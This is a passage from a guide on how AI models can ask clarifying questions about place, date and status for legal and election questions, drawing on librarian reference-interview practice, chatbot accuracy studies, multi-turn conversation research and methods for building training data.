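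"Which state was the home in?" falls between the two. It is open by the usual test, because "yes" or "no" can't answer it, but only a short list of replies makes sense, so it is easiest to call it a short-answer question. White, in *Questions in Reference Interviews*, analysed 610 questions that search specialists and their clients asked each other before database searches, and short-answer questions predominated on both sides. About half of all the questions were verification questions, which check whether something is so.

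Neutral questions are open questions that don't presuppose what the problem is. Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral questioning*, recommend that librarians use them to find out the reader's situation, the gap in the reader's knowledge, and how the reader expects to use the answer. A librarian might ask a tenant, "What has happened so far?", "What are you unsure about?" and "What would you like to do next?" A librarian who instead asks "Do you want a book on tenancy law?" assumes that a book would help.

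In *Neutral Questioning*, Lin (2010) explains the advantage of neutral questions over a general invitation to talk. The reader can answer freely, but the librarian controls the conversation by keeping it to the situation, the gap and the use. Lin also called for more empirical research on the technique, so its advantages shouldn't be taken as settled.

For an assistant, the choice depends on what it already knows.

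| What the assistant knows | Type of question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which fact is missing | closed or short-answer | "Which state was the home in?" |
| Which fact is missing, and its probable value | verification | "Was this home in Texas too?" |
| Too little to tell which rule matters | neutral | "What has your landlord done so far, and what would you like to happen?" |

Someone who asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit has made the subject clear, so a neutral question would waste her time. She might describe the carpet at length without mentioning that she lives in Texas. But if she writes, "My landlord is cheating me. What are my rights?", the assistant doesn't know whether the problem is a deposit, a rent increase or an eviction. A closed question would be a guess, and even if the assistant knew her state, it wouldn't know which law to look up.

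The Association of Research Libraries' *SPEC Kit 296*, a survey report with sample documents from member libraries, reprints a guide to interviewing. The guide recommends listening, paraphrasing and open questions, but warns that staff may still have to ask directly for certain facts. Often a neutral question has to come before a closed one. For example, once the tenant has explained that her landlord kept the whole deposit, the assistant can ask where the home was.

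Verification questions save the user effort. If the user has been discussing a flat in Houston, the assistant can ask "Was this home in Texas too?" and the user can answer in one word. But a person who is tired or in a hurry may say yes without thinking, particularly to a long question. The assistant should therefore verify one fact at a time, and only when the conversation gives it a reason to expect a particular answer.

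### What law libraries have their staff ask

Every day, law librarians have to find the facts that decide an answer. The Maryland Thurgood Marshall State Law Library's *Best Practices for Legal Reference* (2025), written for staff in public libraries, lists "Where is this happening?" as its first clarifying question. In its example, a caller wants to change her child support payments. The librarian doesn't ask that question at the start, and describes Maryland's forms and gives her the number of the county's family help centre before she mentions that she lives in Delaware and got divorced there.

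That librarian had a better excuse for assuming a location than an AI assistant does, because most people who telephone a Maryland library probably need Maryland law, while an assistant's users could be anywhere.

The EveryLibrary checklist also includes the question of whether the reader needs the law as it was passed or as it stands today. That is sensible to ask a lawyer or a student, but a tenant can't answer it because she doesn't know which version applies to her. She may well say "today" because she is asking today, and that would give a rent-stabilised tenant with an old lease the wrong rule. The assistant should ask about the event that determines which version applies, then work out the version for her.

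The question also has to ask about the right event. New York's new rule covers leases and renewals "entered into" on or after its effective date, and parties normally enter into a lease when they sign it. "When did your lease start?" could therefore mislead, because someone may sign in October for a lease that begins in December. A safer question is "Did you sign your latest lease or renewal before 15 November 2025?" It is closed, and the tenant doesn't have to remember an exact day.

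Documents can be more reliable than memory. The Maryland Thurgood Marshall State Law Library describes a reader who asks for a form for a "mandible". The librarian asks to see the papers in his hand and finds the word "mandamus", a type of court order. This suggests that an assistant could ask for the title or date of a letter when the user seems unsure of a term. EveryLibrary similarly recommends asking to see any court order or bill behind the request.

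Another question in the Maryland guide, "What are you trying to accomplish today?", is close to Dervin and Dewdney's question about use. It helps when people come to the desk and describe a whole crisis. Someone who is losing a home may talk about the loss in general, when the urgent task is to ask the court to postpone the sale. An assistant that knows the goal can also choose which fact to ask for first, since a court date might matter more then than anything else about the debt.

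### Wording the deposit questions

Here are some ways to ask for the missing place in the deposit case.

| Question | What is likely to happen |
|---|---|
| "Could you give me more details?" | The tenant doesn't know which details matter and describes the carpet. |
| "Which jurisdiction governs your tenancy?" | She has to do the legal analysis, in a lawyer's vocabulary. |
| "Where are you?" | She gives her present location, which may not be where she rented. |
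| "Was the home in California?" | If she says no, almost every other place remains possible. |
| "Where was the home you rented? The deadline depends on the state or country." | She gives the right place and knows why it matters. |

The first question is the easiest to write, and a model can learn in training to ask it habitually. It is also the least useful, because it leaves the user to identify the deciding fact, which was the assistant's job. The fourth can work if the assistant has good evidence for California, but otherwise the assistant is just guessing.

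A tenant might still answer the last version with "Portland", which could be in Oregon or Maine, and an assistant that notices this has to ask again. "Which city and state?" would prevent the problem for Americans but read oddly to someone in Leeds. A product whose users all live in one country can use that country's terms, but a general assistant is probably better off asking "Where?"

If the tenant lives in New York City, the assistant next needs to know the type of tenancy. "Rent-regulated" is too broad, so the assistant has to name the categories: "Is the flat rent-stabilised, rent-controlled or neither? You may find this in your lease, and it's fine if you're not sure." Only a tenant who answers "rent-stabilised" then needs to say when she signed the lease.

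Asking these questions one at a time lets most people skip the ones that don't concern them. Suppose 20% of tenants who ask rent in New York, and half of those have a rent-stabilised flat. If the assistant asks for each fact only when the previous reply makes it relevant, the average tenant supplies 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3 facts. A form that asked everybody for all three would collect more than twice as many and puzzle people in Texas with a question about rent stabilisation.

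E-mail is an exception because each exchange may take a day, so it is better to ask for everything at once. One question can also ask for two facts when everyone has to give both. For example, an assistant can ask a tenant who wants to know whether her landlord is late, "Where was the home, and when did you move out?" Fox (2026), in *The Rules of Law*, recommends that libraries use a request form for legal questions, with space for a court date and for the sources the reader has already tried. A form works well in a library because the reader can fill it in before the interview.

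### Saying why the fact matters

People react badly to questions that seem to have no purpose. *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview* (1997) warns that a librarian who asks "Why do you want this information?" may get an unproductive or even hostile reply, because "why" can sound like either a request for context or a demand that the reader justify the request. The article recommends explaining the context of the question or asking a neutral question instead. It bases this advice on theories of language and cognition and doesn't measure how much giving reasons helps.

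Librarians in chat sometimes explain why they are asking a question. In one stock message among Radford and Connaway's examples, the librarian asks whether the request is for a school assignment and, if so, for which grade, explaining that she wants to avoid sending something too hard or too easy. A student can then see how the librarian will use the answer, and an adult who isn't in school can say what level she needs.

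A good reason for asking is specific. "To help you better, please tell me your location" explains nothing, because it would fit any question. If the assistant says "The deadline is different in each state," the tenant knows she can give just her state and not her address. A specific reason also helps users notice when the assistant has misunderstood them. A user asking about a holding deposit in England might see the words "after you moved out" in the reason and explain that she never moved in.

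### Asking about immigration status

Explaining why the assistant is asking matters most when the fact it needs is sensitive. Suppose someone writes, "I'm working here on a visa and I've been offered a better job. Can I take it?" Some countries tie certain work visas to one employer, so the answer depends on the country and on whether this person's permission to work has such a limit.

"What is your immigration status?" is a poor question here. It may frighten the user, and a truthful reply such as "work visa" doesn't establish whether they can change employers. "Are you here legally?" is worse because it sounds like an accusation and asks for the wrong fact. A person can be in a country lawfully and still not be free to change employers.

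The assistant can start by asking, "Which country are you working in? The rules on changing jobs depend on it." It could then ask, "Does your visa or permit limit you to one employer? If it does, you may need new permission before you start the job. You don't have to tell me which visa you have."

The second question asks for the least sensitive fact that is enough to determine the answer. To find it, a team can group the possible statuses by the answer they lead to, just as an assistant can group places that share a rule, and then ask only which group the user is in. Suppose a country has six equally common kinds of work permit, three of which are tied to an employer, and the answer depends only on whether the permit is tied. A user who names her exact permit reveals log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of information about herself, while one who says only that her permit is tied reveals 1 bit and gets the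 same answer.

The same method works for other kinds of status. If a benefit starts at 65, the assistant can ask "Are you 65 or over?" instead of asking for a date of birth. If a rule depends on an income threshold, the assistant can ask whether the user's income is above it. But the fact the assistant needs can change during the conversation. If the worker goes on to ask how to apply for new permission, the answer may depend on the exact visa, and the assistant can then ask for it and explain why it is now needed.

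A drawback of grouping is that the user has to do some of the classification. She may know which visa she has but not whether it is tied to her employer. The Maryland law library's question, "Do you have any paperwork?", is a good solution. A librarian looks at the paper and hands it back, but an uploaded visa would give the assistant's provider a name, a date of birth and a document number, so the assistant should ask for less: "Does your permit or approval letter name an employer? Please leave out your name and any reference numbers."

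Some facts are better left for the user to raise. California's rule on unpaid rent can depend on recent violence in the home, but almost no assistant should ask about that in response to a deposit question. A conditional warning is enough: "If you gave notice because of violence against someone in the home, a different rule may apply to the rent."

### Accepting "I don't know"

Users may not know some facts about their own lives, and a closed question can push them to guess. A tenant asked to choose between "rent-stabilised" and "rent-controlled" may pick the term she has heard more often. Adding "or not sure" lengthens the question by two or three words and prevents the assistant from treating a guess as a fact.

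When the user is unsure, the assistant can ask once for something easier to check. "Does your lease have a page about rent stabilisation?" is easier to answer than a question about the legal category. For a date, "Was it before or after you renewed last winter?" may help someone who has lost the paper. If the user still doesn't know, the assistant should stop asking and give the answer for each remaining case. Rephrasing the same question suggests to the user that they have done something wrong.

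If a user says "I'd rather not say", the assistant should give the same conditional answer as it would for "I don't know", without asking why. The lawyers who discussed chatbots with Cheong and colleagues worried that a court could obtain what users had typed, so a user may have good reasons to keep quiet about her status. The question can make clear in advance that she doesn't have to answer, for example, "If you'd prefer not to say, I can explain both cases."

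### Where the comparison with librarians fails

A legal reference interview has a different aim from a conversation with an assistant. Fox explains that the librarian tries to identify resources for the reader to consult and leaves the reader to find the answer in them. This is partly because state laws prohibit practising law without a licence. Even a librarian who is also a licensed lawyer may not give legal advice at the desk or fill in a form for a reader.

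The Maryland Thurgood Marshall State Law Library's guide defines legal information as objective facts about law or procedure, which don't require personal details, and legal advice as dependent on the specifics of someone's situation. This distinction affects which questions staff can ask, and the guide has them rephrase requests to fit it. For example, when a tenant asks whether her former landlord can make her pay for repairs after returning the deposit, the librarian replies that the tenant seems to be looking for information about the return of security deposits. Staff may not tell her how the law applies to her.

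An assistant usually selects the rule and states the result, so it needs facts that a librarian can leave to the reader. Someone with a printed guide to New York's deposit law can read the exceptions and see whether one applies to her flat, which she can't do if she only receives the reply "14 days". The guide also has the state's name at the top, so a reader from Texas may notice that it's the wrong one.

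Librarians therefore have little experience with the last few questions an assistant may need to ask, such as when a tenant signed her lease or whether a permit names an employer. Their guides are most useful at the start of the conversation, when the assistant needs to establish the place, the subject and the goal. A lawyer's first meeting with a client is probably a closer model for the narrower questions that follow, although the lawyer is licensed to advise on the answers and must keep them confidential.

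## Using the facts once the user has given them

When a tenant replies "Texas", that settles which state's law applies, but the assistant can still get that law wrong. It may have learned an old version or leave out a condition. It may also lose track of the reply a few messages later. Election questions are a good way to measure the first two faults because voting rules differ by state and change often.

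### Election answers when the state is known

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six free-to-use models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and online manipulation. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five questions built on false or disputed claims. In June 2026 they put every question to every model in both English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 responses. They set the location of each query to the relevant state and switched on web search, so the models had the location and could look up the state's rules.

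In English, 71% of answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% had the main point right but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. About 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise wrong. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete. Omissions caused nearly two-thirds of that 16-point drop, so people who asked in Spanish often got the right rule without its exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% in English and 82% in Spanish, while Meta's Muse Spark got 61% and 38%.

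Many of the outdated answers concerned rules that had changed recently. In Arizona, voters whose signature on a mail ballot doesn't match the one on file have a few days to confirm that it is theirs. Five of the six models gave the limit as five business days after the election, but in 2026 it was five calendar days. For the election on Tuesday 3 November, a voter who relied on the old rule would have expected a deadline of Tuesday 10 November, but the deadline was Sunday 8 November. The shorter limit comes from a temporary law for elections from 2024 to 2026, so five business days may be correct again in 2027 unless the legislature extends the law.

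Courts change rules too. Each of the six models, in at least one language, told Pennsylvania voters that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the date on the outer envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled in 2025 that they could not. An assistant that reads only the statute can easily miss such a change.

Models also leave out rules they can find when someone asks about them directly. Utah's mail ballots have a field for four digits of an identification number, but if the voter leaves the field blank, officials can check the signature instead. When the question was about this field, 10 of 12 responses mentioned the signature check. Of 36 responses to broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the field, and 4 of those explained that the signature was enough.

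The differences between states suggest two separate problems. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers fully right, and the scores were fairly close together. De la Fuente and colleagues think up-to-date information was hard for any model to find there. In North Carolina, the scores ranged from 27% to 87%, which probably reflects differences between the models. Better search would help more with the first problem than the second.

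The 29% applies only to the states ISD tested, which it chose partly for their recent changes and legal disputes. ISD ran each prompt only once. With 150 English answers per model, a score of 64% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the four weakest models (61% to 66%) may be equally good. ISD accessed five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack some of the consumer apps' safeguards.

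### Two tests with different results

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) reports lower error rates than ISD does. It covers two rounds of tests on ChatGPT and the AI summaries in Google search.

| Test | When | Systems | Wrong or outdated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, first round | September–October 2025 | ChatGPT and Google | 8.2% and 6.9% |
| States United, second round | January–February 2026 | ChatGPT and Google | 0% |
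| ISD | June 2026 | six models | 12% in English, 18% in Spanish |

The questions explain much of the difference. States United mostly asked basic ones, such as how to register or when the primary is. More than half of ISD's ordinary questions were specific to one state, and many concerned unusual or changing rules. The zero also includes at least 79 of the 402 responses in which Google returned only a list of links, and so gave no deadline that could be wrong. The two rounds also covered different questions and states, so better chatbots aren't the only reason for the drop to zero.

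States United counted omissions separately and found that ChatGPT left out some declared candidates in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. So chatbots now seem fairly reliable on simple questions once they have the user's state, but much less reliable on exceptions, recent changes and lists that keep growing.

### Some places are harder than others

*Place Matters* tested whether models know the law of some places better than others. The researchers took 100 problems from an online legal advice forum, 25 each on housing, employment, family law, and crime and traffic, and removed any clues to location. They then put each problem to three models from late 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Comparing each legal system's solution to the same practical problem is easier than comparing statutes directly,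 because one country may put in a single code what another spreads over five acts.

The models had to answer, cite a specific provision and summarise it. The researchers sampled ten responses to each prompt and kept the most frequent one. Two lawyers then compared the summaries with the law.

| Place | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

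The first column makes the models look worse than a user would find them. In a problem about a late deposit, a model correctly answered that a Californian landlord has 21 days to return it, but the lawyers marked a minor error because the model cited the wrong subsection. Major errors are a better guide to the risk, although the lawyers were grading the summary of the law and not the answer itself.

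Housing had the highest error rate of the four subjects, at 65%. The models cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney, 32 times and never summarised it accurately. The error rate for Australia's federal Fair Work Act was 39%. The researchers suggest that models learn less about smaller jurisdictions because people write less about them online, but they didn't test this. These models are two years old, and newer ones can search the web. Still, a team should check its assistant's answers separately for each place, since accurate answers about California are weak evidence that its answers about Sydney will be accurate.

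In the study, the lawyers also found fewer errors when more of the ten responses were identical (a rank correlation of −0.89). Once the user has supplied the facts, disagreement among samples probably means that the model doesn't know the law, so the assistant should search or admit that it is unsure. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model does know the law, since five models agreed on Arizona's old deadline and were wrong.

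### Losing facts over several turns

A clarifying question splits the problem across at least two messages, and the split itself can make the answer worse. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as programming, school mathematics and summarising, and cut each into pieces. A simulated user opened with the general request, then revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models tested scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once.

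Models kept 95% of their original score when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Most of it came from inconsistency. A model's best attempts were only 16% worse when the pieces arrived over several turns, but the gap between its good and bad attempts more than doubled. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the loss appeared even when the instruction came in just two pieces, which is what happens when an assistant asks one question and gets one reply.

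Answering too early seems to be part of the problem. In the programming and mathematics tasks, models that first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation scored 30.9 on average, against 64.4 for those that waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, but *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the cause more directly by replaying 2,973 such conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The final score rose by an average of 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a model's own earlier replies do lower its score, but only slightly on average.

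The effect may be larger in particular conversations. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one earlier reply at a time. In 64% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. That figure is probably a little high, because each conversation had about six replies to replace and some results would have improved by chance.

If an assistant gives part of the answer before it asks, as in "It's probably 21 days. Where was the home?", the guess stays in the conversation and may pull the next answer towards California's deadline, even if the home was elsewhere. General advice such as "Send your landlord your new address in writing" avoids this risk because it doesn't include a deadline.

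Laban and colleagues expected simple tasks to suffer less, and giving a deposit deadline is much simpler than writing a computer program. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026) tested short factual answers. The study split 750 questions into clues, gave ten models passages from a document search at every turn, and scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. Scores fell by 11.7% when the search used everything the user had written so far, and by 16.3% when it used only the latest message. If the latest message is just "Texas", for example, searching for it won't find the deposit rule. However, a simple keyword search did better with the latest message alone.

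Even when the search had found every necessary passage in both conditions, answers over several turns scored 11.6 points lower out of 100. The loss varied a lot between models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest overall, lost 5.4 points on average, while the smaller Gemma-4-31B lost only 0.7.

Restating the facts helps. In the tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o scored as follows on four of the tasks.

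| How GPT-4o received the facts | Score |
|---|---|
| one piece per message | 59.1 |
| each message repeated all earlier pieces | 65.3 |
| one piece per message, then a final message with everything | 76.6 |
| everything as a list in one new message | 90.9 |

On this evidence, the best remedy is to combine the user's messages into one complete question and answer that without the earlier conversation. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) likewise recovered much of the loss by rewriting the user's input. It also criticizes Laban and colleagues for using passive simulated users who never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. Handa and Azad found that repeating earlier facts eliminated the loss for some search systems, mainly those that first use a model to pick out names and keywords. Training is another option. *Multi-Turn Reasoning When Context Arrives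 in Pieces* (2026) reports that training on mathematics problems given in pieces also helped with other kinds of material.

### From the reply to the answer

Suppose a tenant has asked whether her landlord is late returning her deposit, and the assistant has asked where the home was and when she moved out. She replies, "Houston, 3 November." The assistant should first turn the conversation into a complete question: "Is a landlord in Texas late if the tenant left the home on 3 November 2026 and has not received her deposit by 5 December?" It should also repeat the place and date in its answer so that she can correct a mistake.

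Next, it searches for the rule, naming Texas in the query so that the search engine doesn't use her present location. Searching is important because, in the ISD test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and fewer than one in ten of the uncited answers in Spanish were. The kind of source mattered less than one might expect, since the two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, took 95% and 38% of their citations from government pages. Official pages are still the best place to look because, as States United points out, the office that runs a procedure is usually the first to publish a change to it.

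An official page can be out of date, so the assistant has to check when the event happened, when the rule began and ended, and when the page was last updated. It should then look for later amendments and court rulings. The product must also give the model today's date. In a test ISD ran in June 2026, DeepSeek's model treated 2025 as the current election year in 36 responses.

The answer should state its scope and the date the rule was checked, for example: "For a home in Texas, the landlord has 30 days after you move out. If you left on 3 November, the deadline was 3 December, so he's late, provided you've given him your new address in writing. I checked the Texas Property Code on 5 December 2026." If the assistant can't confirm that the rule is current, it should say so and link to the official page. ChatGPT already refers users to official sites more often when it can't work out the answer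 itself. It mentioned the state's election site in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place, which it couldn't find without an address, but in only 33.6% of its other answers.

Finally, the assistant has to remember what each fact refers to. With the note "Old home: Houston, left 3 November 2026", it can use Oklahoma law if the tenant asks about her new flat in Oklahoma, and go back to Texas law when she asks about the deposit again.

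### Two states and an old rule

In a harder case, a user writes, "I live in Duluth, Minnesota, and work in Superior, Wisconsin. A colleague who lives in Wisconsin witnessed my absentee ballot, and the election office rejected it. Was she allowed to be my witness?"

The user has named two states, but Minnesota law applies because he votes where he lives, even if he is writing from work and his phone's location is in Wisconsin. He hasn't said when the election was, which matters because Minnesota changed its rule on witnesses in 2024. According to de la Fuente and colleagues, a witness used to have to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, but now any US citizen aged 18 or over can be one. The assistant should therefore ask, "Which election was the ballot for? The rule on witnesses changed in 2024."

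He replies that it was the city election in November 2023. The assistant can now answer: "For a Minnesota ballot in November 2023, your witness had to be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary. If your colleague was neither, she didn't qualify, and that may be why the office rejected your ballot. The office can tell you the actual reason. The rule changed in 2024, and she can now be your witness if she's a US citizen and at least 18."

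In the ISD test, models often gave Minnesotans the old witness rule, which was a mistake for anyone voting in 2026. The old rule is right for this user, so a model that always preferred the latest law would get his case wrong. A model that had never learned of the change would get it right by accident.

If he had replied "2024", the assistant would have had to find out what day the change took effect, and whether the change applies based on the date of the election or the date the witness signed. It would need both facts to know whether to ask which of the year's elections he meant.

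Suppose he adds, "And did my employer have to give me time off to vote?" This is a question about employment, so the assistant should start with the law of Wisconsin, where he works, as it stood in November 2023. It then has to check whether that law covers people who vote in another state, and whether Minnesota's law covers residents who work in another state. If the statutes don't settle this, the assistant should explain what each state's law provides and suggest that he ask the labour department in Wisconsin. Asking him for more facts wouldn't help, because the uncertainty is in the law.

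| Fact | Matters for |
|---|---|
| lived in Duluth in November 2023 | the witness rule |
| worked in Superior in November 2023 | time off to vote |
| colleague lives in Wisconsin | whether she qualified as a witness |

A few messages later he writes, "I've just moved to Phoenix. Can my new neighbour witness my next ballot?" The assistant should look up Arizona's rules, starting with whether a mail ballot there needs a witness. It should still remember that he lived in Duluth in 2023, because the move doesn't change which law applied to the rejected ballot.

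## Building the training examples

A model needs training examples that contain an incomplete question, a useful clarifying question, the user's reply and the correct final answer, so that it learns when to ask and how to use the reply. Ordinary preference data usually stop before the reply, which can teach a model not to ask.

### Why preference data discourage questions

A rater comparing single replies may see "Your landlord has 21 days" as a complete answer and "Where was the home?" as a delay, because the question's value depends on a later answer that the rater never sees. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models so often presume one reading of a question. When the researchers asked "Who is the highest paid football player?" in May 2024, GPT-4 named Cristiano Ronaldo and Karim Benzema,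 Gemini named an American quarterback, and neither asked which sport the user meant.

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) found some support for this in UltraFeedback, a synthetic preference dataset. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred responses and 18.4% of the rejected ones. The count includes offers such as "Would you like more detail?", so it is weak evidence about clarifying questions.

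The researchers also trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on these preferences and had it play the supporter in emotional-support conversations. The longer it trained, the less its clarifying questions coincided with the points where people had asked theirs, though it didn't ask fewer of them overall. Instructing ChatGPT 3.5 to ask when necessary produced more clarifying questions, but their timing was no better than chance. These are old models, but the data still has the same structure, so a rater who compares single replies can't see how the conversation would continue after a question.

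### Judging a question by the answer it leads to

Zhang and colleagues continue the conversation before deciding which response was better. Their method works as follows.

1. Take a question with several correct answers, and treat each answer as the one that a different user wants.
2. Have the model write six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Have a simulated user reply to each clarifying question on behalf of each of those users.
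4. Have a model answer the original question again, using the reply.
5. Score each response by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
6. Mark the response with the higher score as preferred. If a question and a direct answer tie, prefer the direct answer.

The score is the fraction of *k* users for whom *ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ, where *y*ᵢ is the answer user *i* wants and *ŷ*ᵢ is the answer they receive. For example, *k* = 4 if four tenants, one each from California, Texas, New York and England, ask how long a landlord has to return a deposit.

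| Response | Who gets the right deadline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "21 days." | the Californian | 1/4 |
| "Was it a house or a flat?" | one tenant, because the model still has to guess | 1/4 |
| "Was the home in California?" | the Californian, and one other by a guess | 2/4 |
| "Where was the home?" | all four | 4/4 |

The question about houses and flats ties with "21 days" and loses, so the method discourages useless questions as well as silent assumptions.

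Zhang and colleagues took real Google queries for which several people had found answers. They used GPT-4 to write clarifying questions for 8,000 examples, then used these for supervised training, where a model learns to imitate the examples. They drew the preferences from another 64,584 queries. They trained three small models and tested them on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of which had more than one answer. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which compare the answers the simulated users received with those they wanted.

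| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| to answer directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| to imitate clarifying questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| the same, then preferences between single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| the same, then preferences based on the final answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

The single-reply preferences came from a reward model, a program that scores responses, trained on 3.8 million comparisons. Judging questions by the final answer beat the reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points.

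The models in the last three rows always asked. A Llama 2 version that could choose between asking and answering scored lower, at 24.3, and asked about 56% of the time. Its choices matched human labels of which questions were ambiguous in 53.7% of cases, compared with an expected 52.1% for random choices at the same rate. The results are therefore much better evidence that the method teaches a model what to ask than that it teaches a model when to ask.

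The training method needs changing for legal questions because a good question scores badly if the model gives the wrong deadline after the user says "Texas". Zhang and colleagues see it as a strength that their model avoids asking questions when it can't use the reply, but in law this would teach a model to guess about the places whose laws it knows least. A team can prevent this by giving the model the official rule before it writes its final answer.

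The simulated user also had access to the intended answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer, but hints can remain. A simulated Texan given the target answer "30 days" might reply, "The place where it's about a month." Such hints may partly explain why asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one answer. A simulated tenant should be told where she lived but nothing about the deadline.

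Later work also judges questions by their results. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* applies this approach to conversations with up to 15 missing details and rewards the assistant for the share of those details it recovers.

### Making incomplete questions by deletion

Incomplete questions with known answers are easiest to make from complete ones. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, prompt a language model to remove or blur details in existing questions and list what it removed. A question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain becomes one about "a patient" with chest pain. In an audit of 50 items, the list of missing details was complete for 45. Some of the problems came from details that weren't strictly necessary for the answer, and a model trained on items like these would learn to ask for irrelevant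 facts.

For place, date and status, a team can check this exactly if it first writes the rules as a table.

1. Collect questions with verified answers for several places, dates and statuses. Give each rule a row with its conditions, its answer and its official source.
2. Write a complete question that fits one row.
3. Delete one fact and find every row that fits the facts that remain. If those rows give more than one answer, label the question "ask" and record which fact is missing. If they all give the same answer, label it "answer".
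4. Look for clues that reveal the deleted fact.
5. Keep the complete version, labelled "answer", as a case where asking is wrong.

Clues to the jurisdiction are easy to overlook. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle requests for information, lists a state's name, a W-2 tax form and Medicare as signs of the United States, and the NHS and Universal Credit as signs of another country. In *CrossLex*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) keep a list of forbidden terms for each legal issue so that the facts of a case don't reveal the legal system.

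A program can look for subtler traces of editing. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier based on short runs of words could distinguish synthetic training items from real ones. A team could use the same check to compare its edited questions with incomplete questions from real users. If the classifier separates them easily, the model might learn to recognise the editing instead of the missing fact.

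The complete versions matter because a model trained only on incomplete questions can score perfectly by always asking for clarification. After Zhao and colleagues trained a model on their dialogues, it answered clear tasks directly only 62.5% of the time, down from 100%. The percentages suggest that there were only eight clear tasks, so the result points to a risk but is too limited to estimate its size.

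The set also needs questions whose answer is the same everywhere. Otherwise the model may learn to ask for a location whenever someone mentions a landlord. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal question-answering system that deliberately has every user select a location before it asks about anything else. That is reasonable for a product that only answers legal questions, but a general assistant will also get questions like "My landlord returned 900 of my 1,200 deposit. What percentage did he keep?", and the answer to that is 25% in every country.

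Several existing collections can supply items.

- *SituatedQA* has factual questions with answers for different places and dates.
- *INCLUDE-2.0* has more than 220,000 exam questions from 86 countries, including questions from driving tests and professional licences. GPT-5.5 labelled which answers vary by region, and people agreed with its labels for 76% of a sample, so someone should check each item.
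- Yang and colleagues wrote 385 groups of facts and worked out the result of each under the law of China, California and Germany. In one, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China the contract may depend on a guardian's approval afterwards, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it.
- *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) has yes-or-no questions on housing law across the American states, each with the statutes that support the answer.

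Exam and benchmark questions are rarely worded the way users would ask them. For example, "What is the maximum permitted speed in a built-up area?" would have to become something like "How fast can I drive in town?"

Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three language models independently agreed on its answer and legal sources. Two legally trained reviewers then checked it. The legal review is worth copying, but requiring the models to agree could remove the most valuable items. If all three models had learned only the old version of a recently changed rule, they would reject the correct answer.

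### One deposit item in all its variants

Suppose the complete question is "I rented a rent-stabilised flat in Queens on a lease I signed in March 2025. How long does my landlord have to return my deposit?" The table shows what happens when a team deletes or changes facts in the question. The table leaves out rent-controlled flats.

| Facts in the message | Answers that remain possible | Label | Correct response |
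|---|---|---|---|
| rent-stabilised, Queens, March 2025 | no set number of days | answer | state the rule |
| rent-stabilised, Queens, January 2026 | 14 days | answer | state the rule |
| rent-stabilised, Queens | 14 days, or no set number | ask (date) | "Did you sign your latest lease or renewal before 15 November 2025?" |
| Queens, March 2025 | 14 days, or no set number | ask (status) | "Is the flat rent-stabilised? Your lease may say." |
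| Queens, January 2026 | 14 days | answer | state the rule |
| March 2025 | any of the deadlines | ask (place) | "Where was the flat?" |
| San Diego | 21 days | answer | state the rule |

The two messages that mention Queens and a lease date don't give the type of tenancy. They differ only in the date, but only one calls for a clarifying question. Pairs like this are useful because the model can't get both right by reacting to the word "Queens" or to the absence of "rent-stabilised".

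To hide the place, the team had to delete "rent-stabilised" as well as "Queens", since "rent-stabilised" suggests New York. The message therefore lacks both the place and the rent-stabilised status, and the record should list both, with the place first.

Every "ask" item then needs a continuation for each possible reply. If the user who gave only the date replies "San Diego", the assistant answers 21 days. If she replies "Leeds", it answers 10 days from when she and the landlord agree the amount. If she replies "Queens", the assistant asks whether the flat is rent-stabilised. If it is, the assistant must use the date from her first message without asking for it again.

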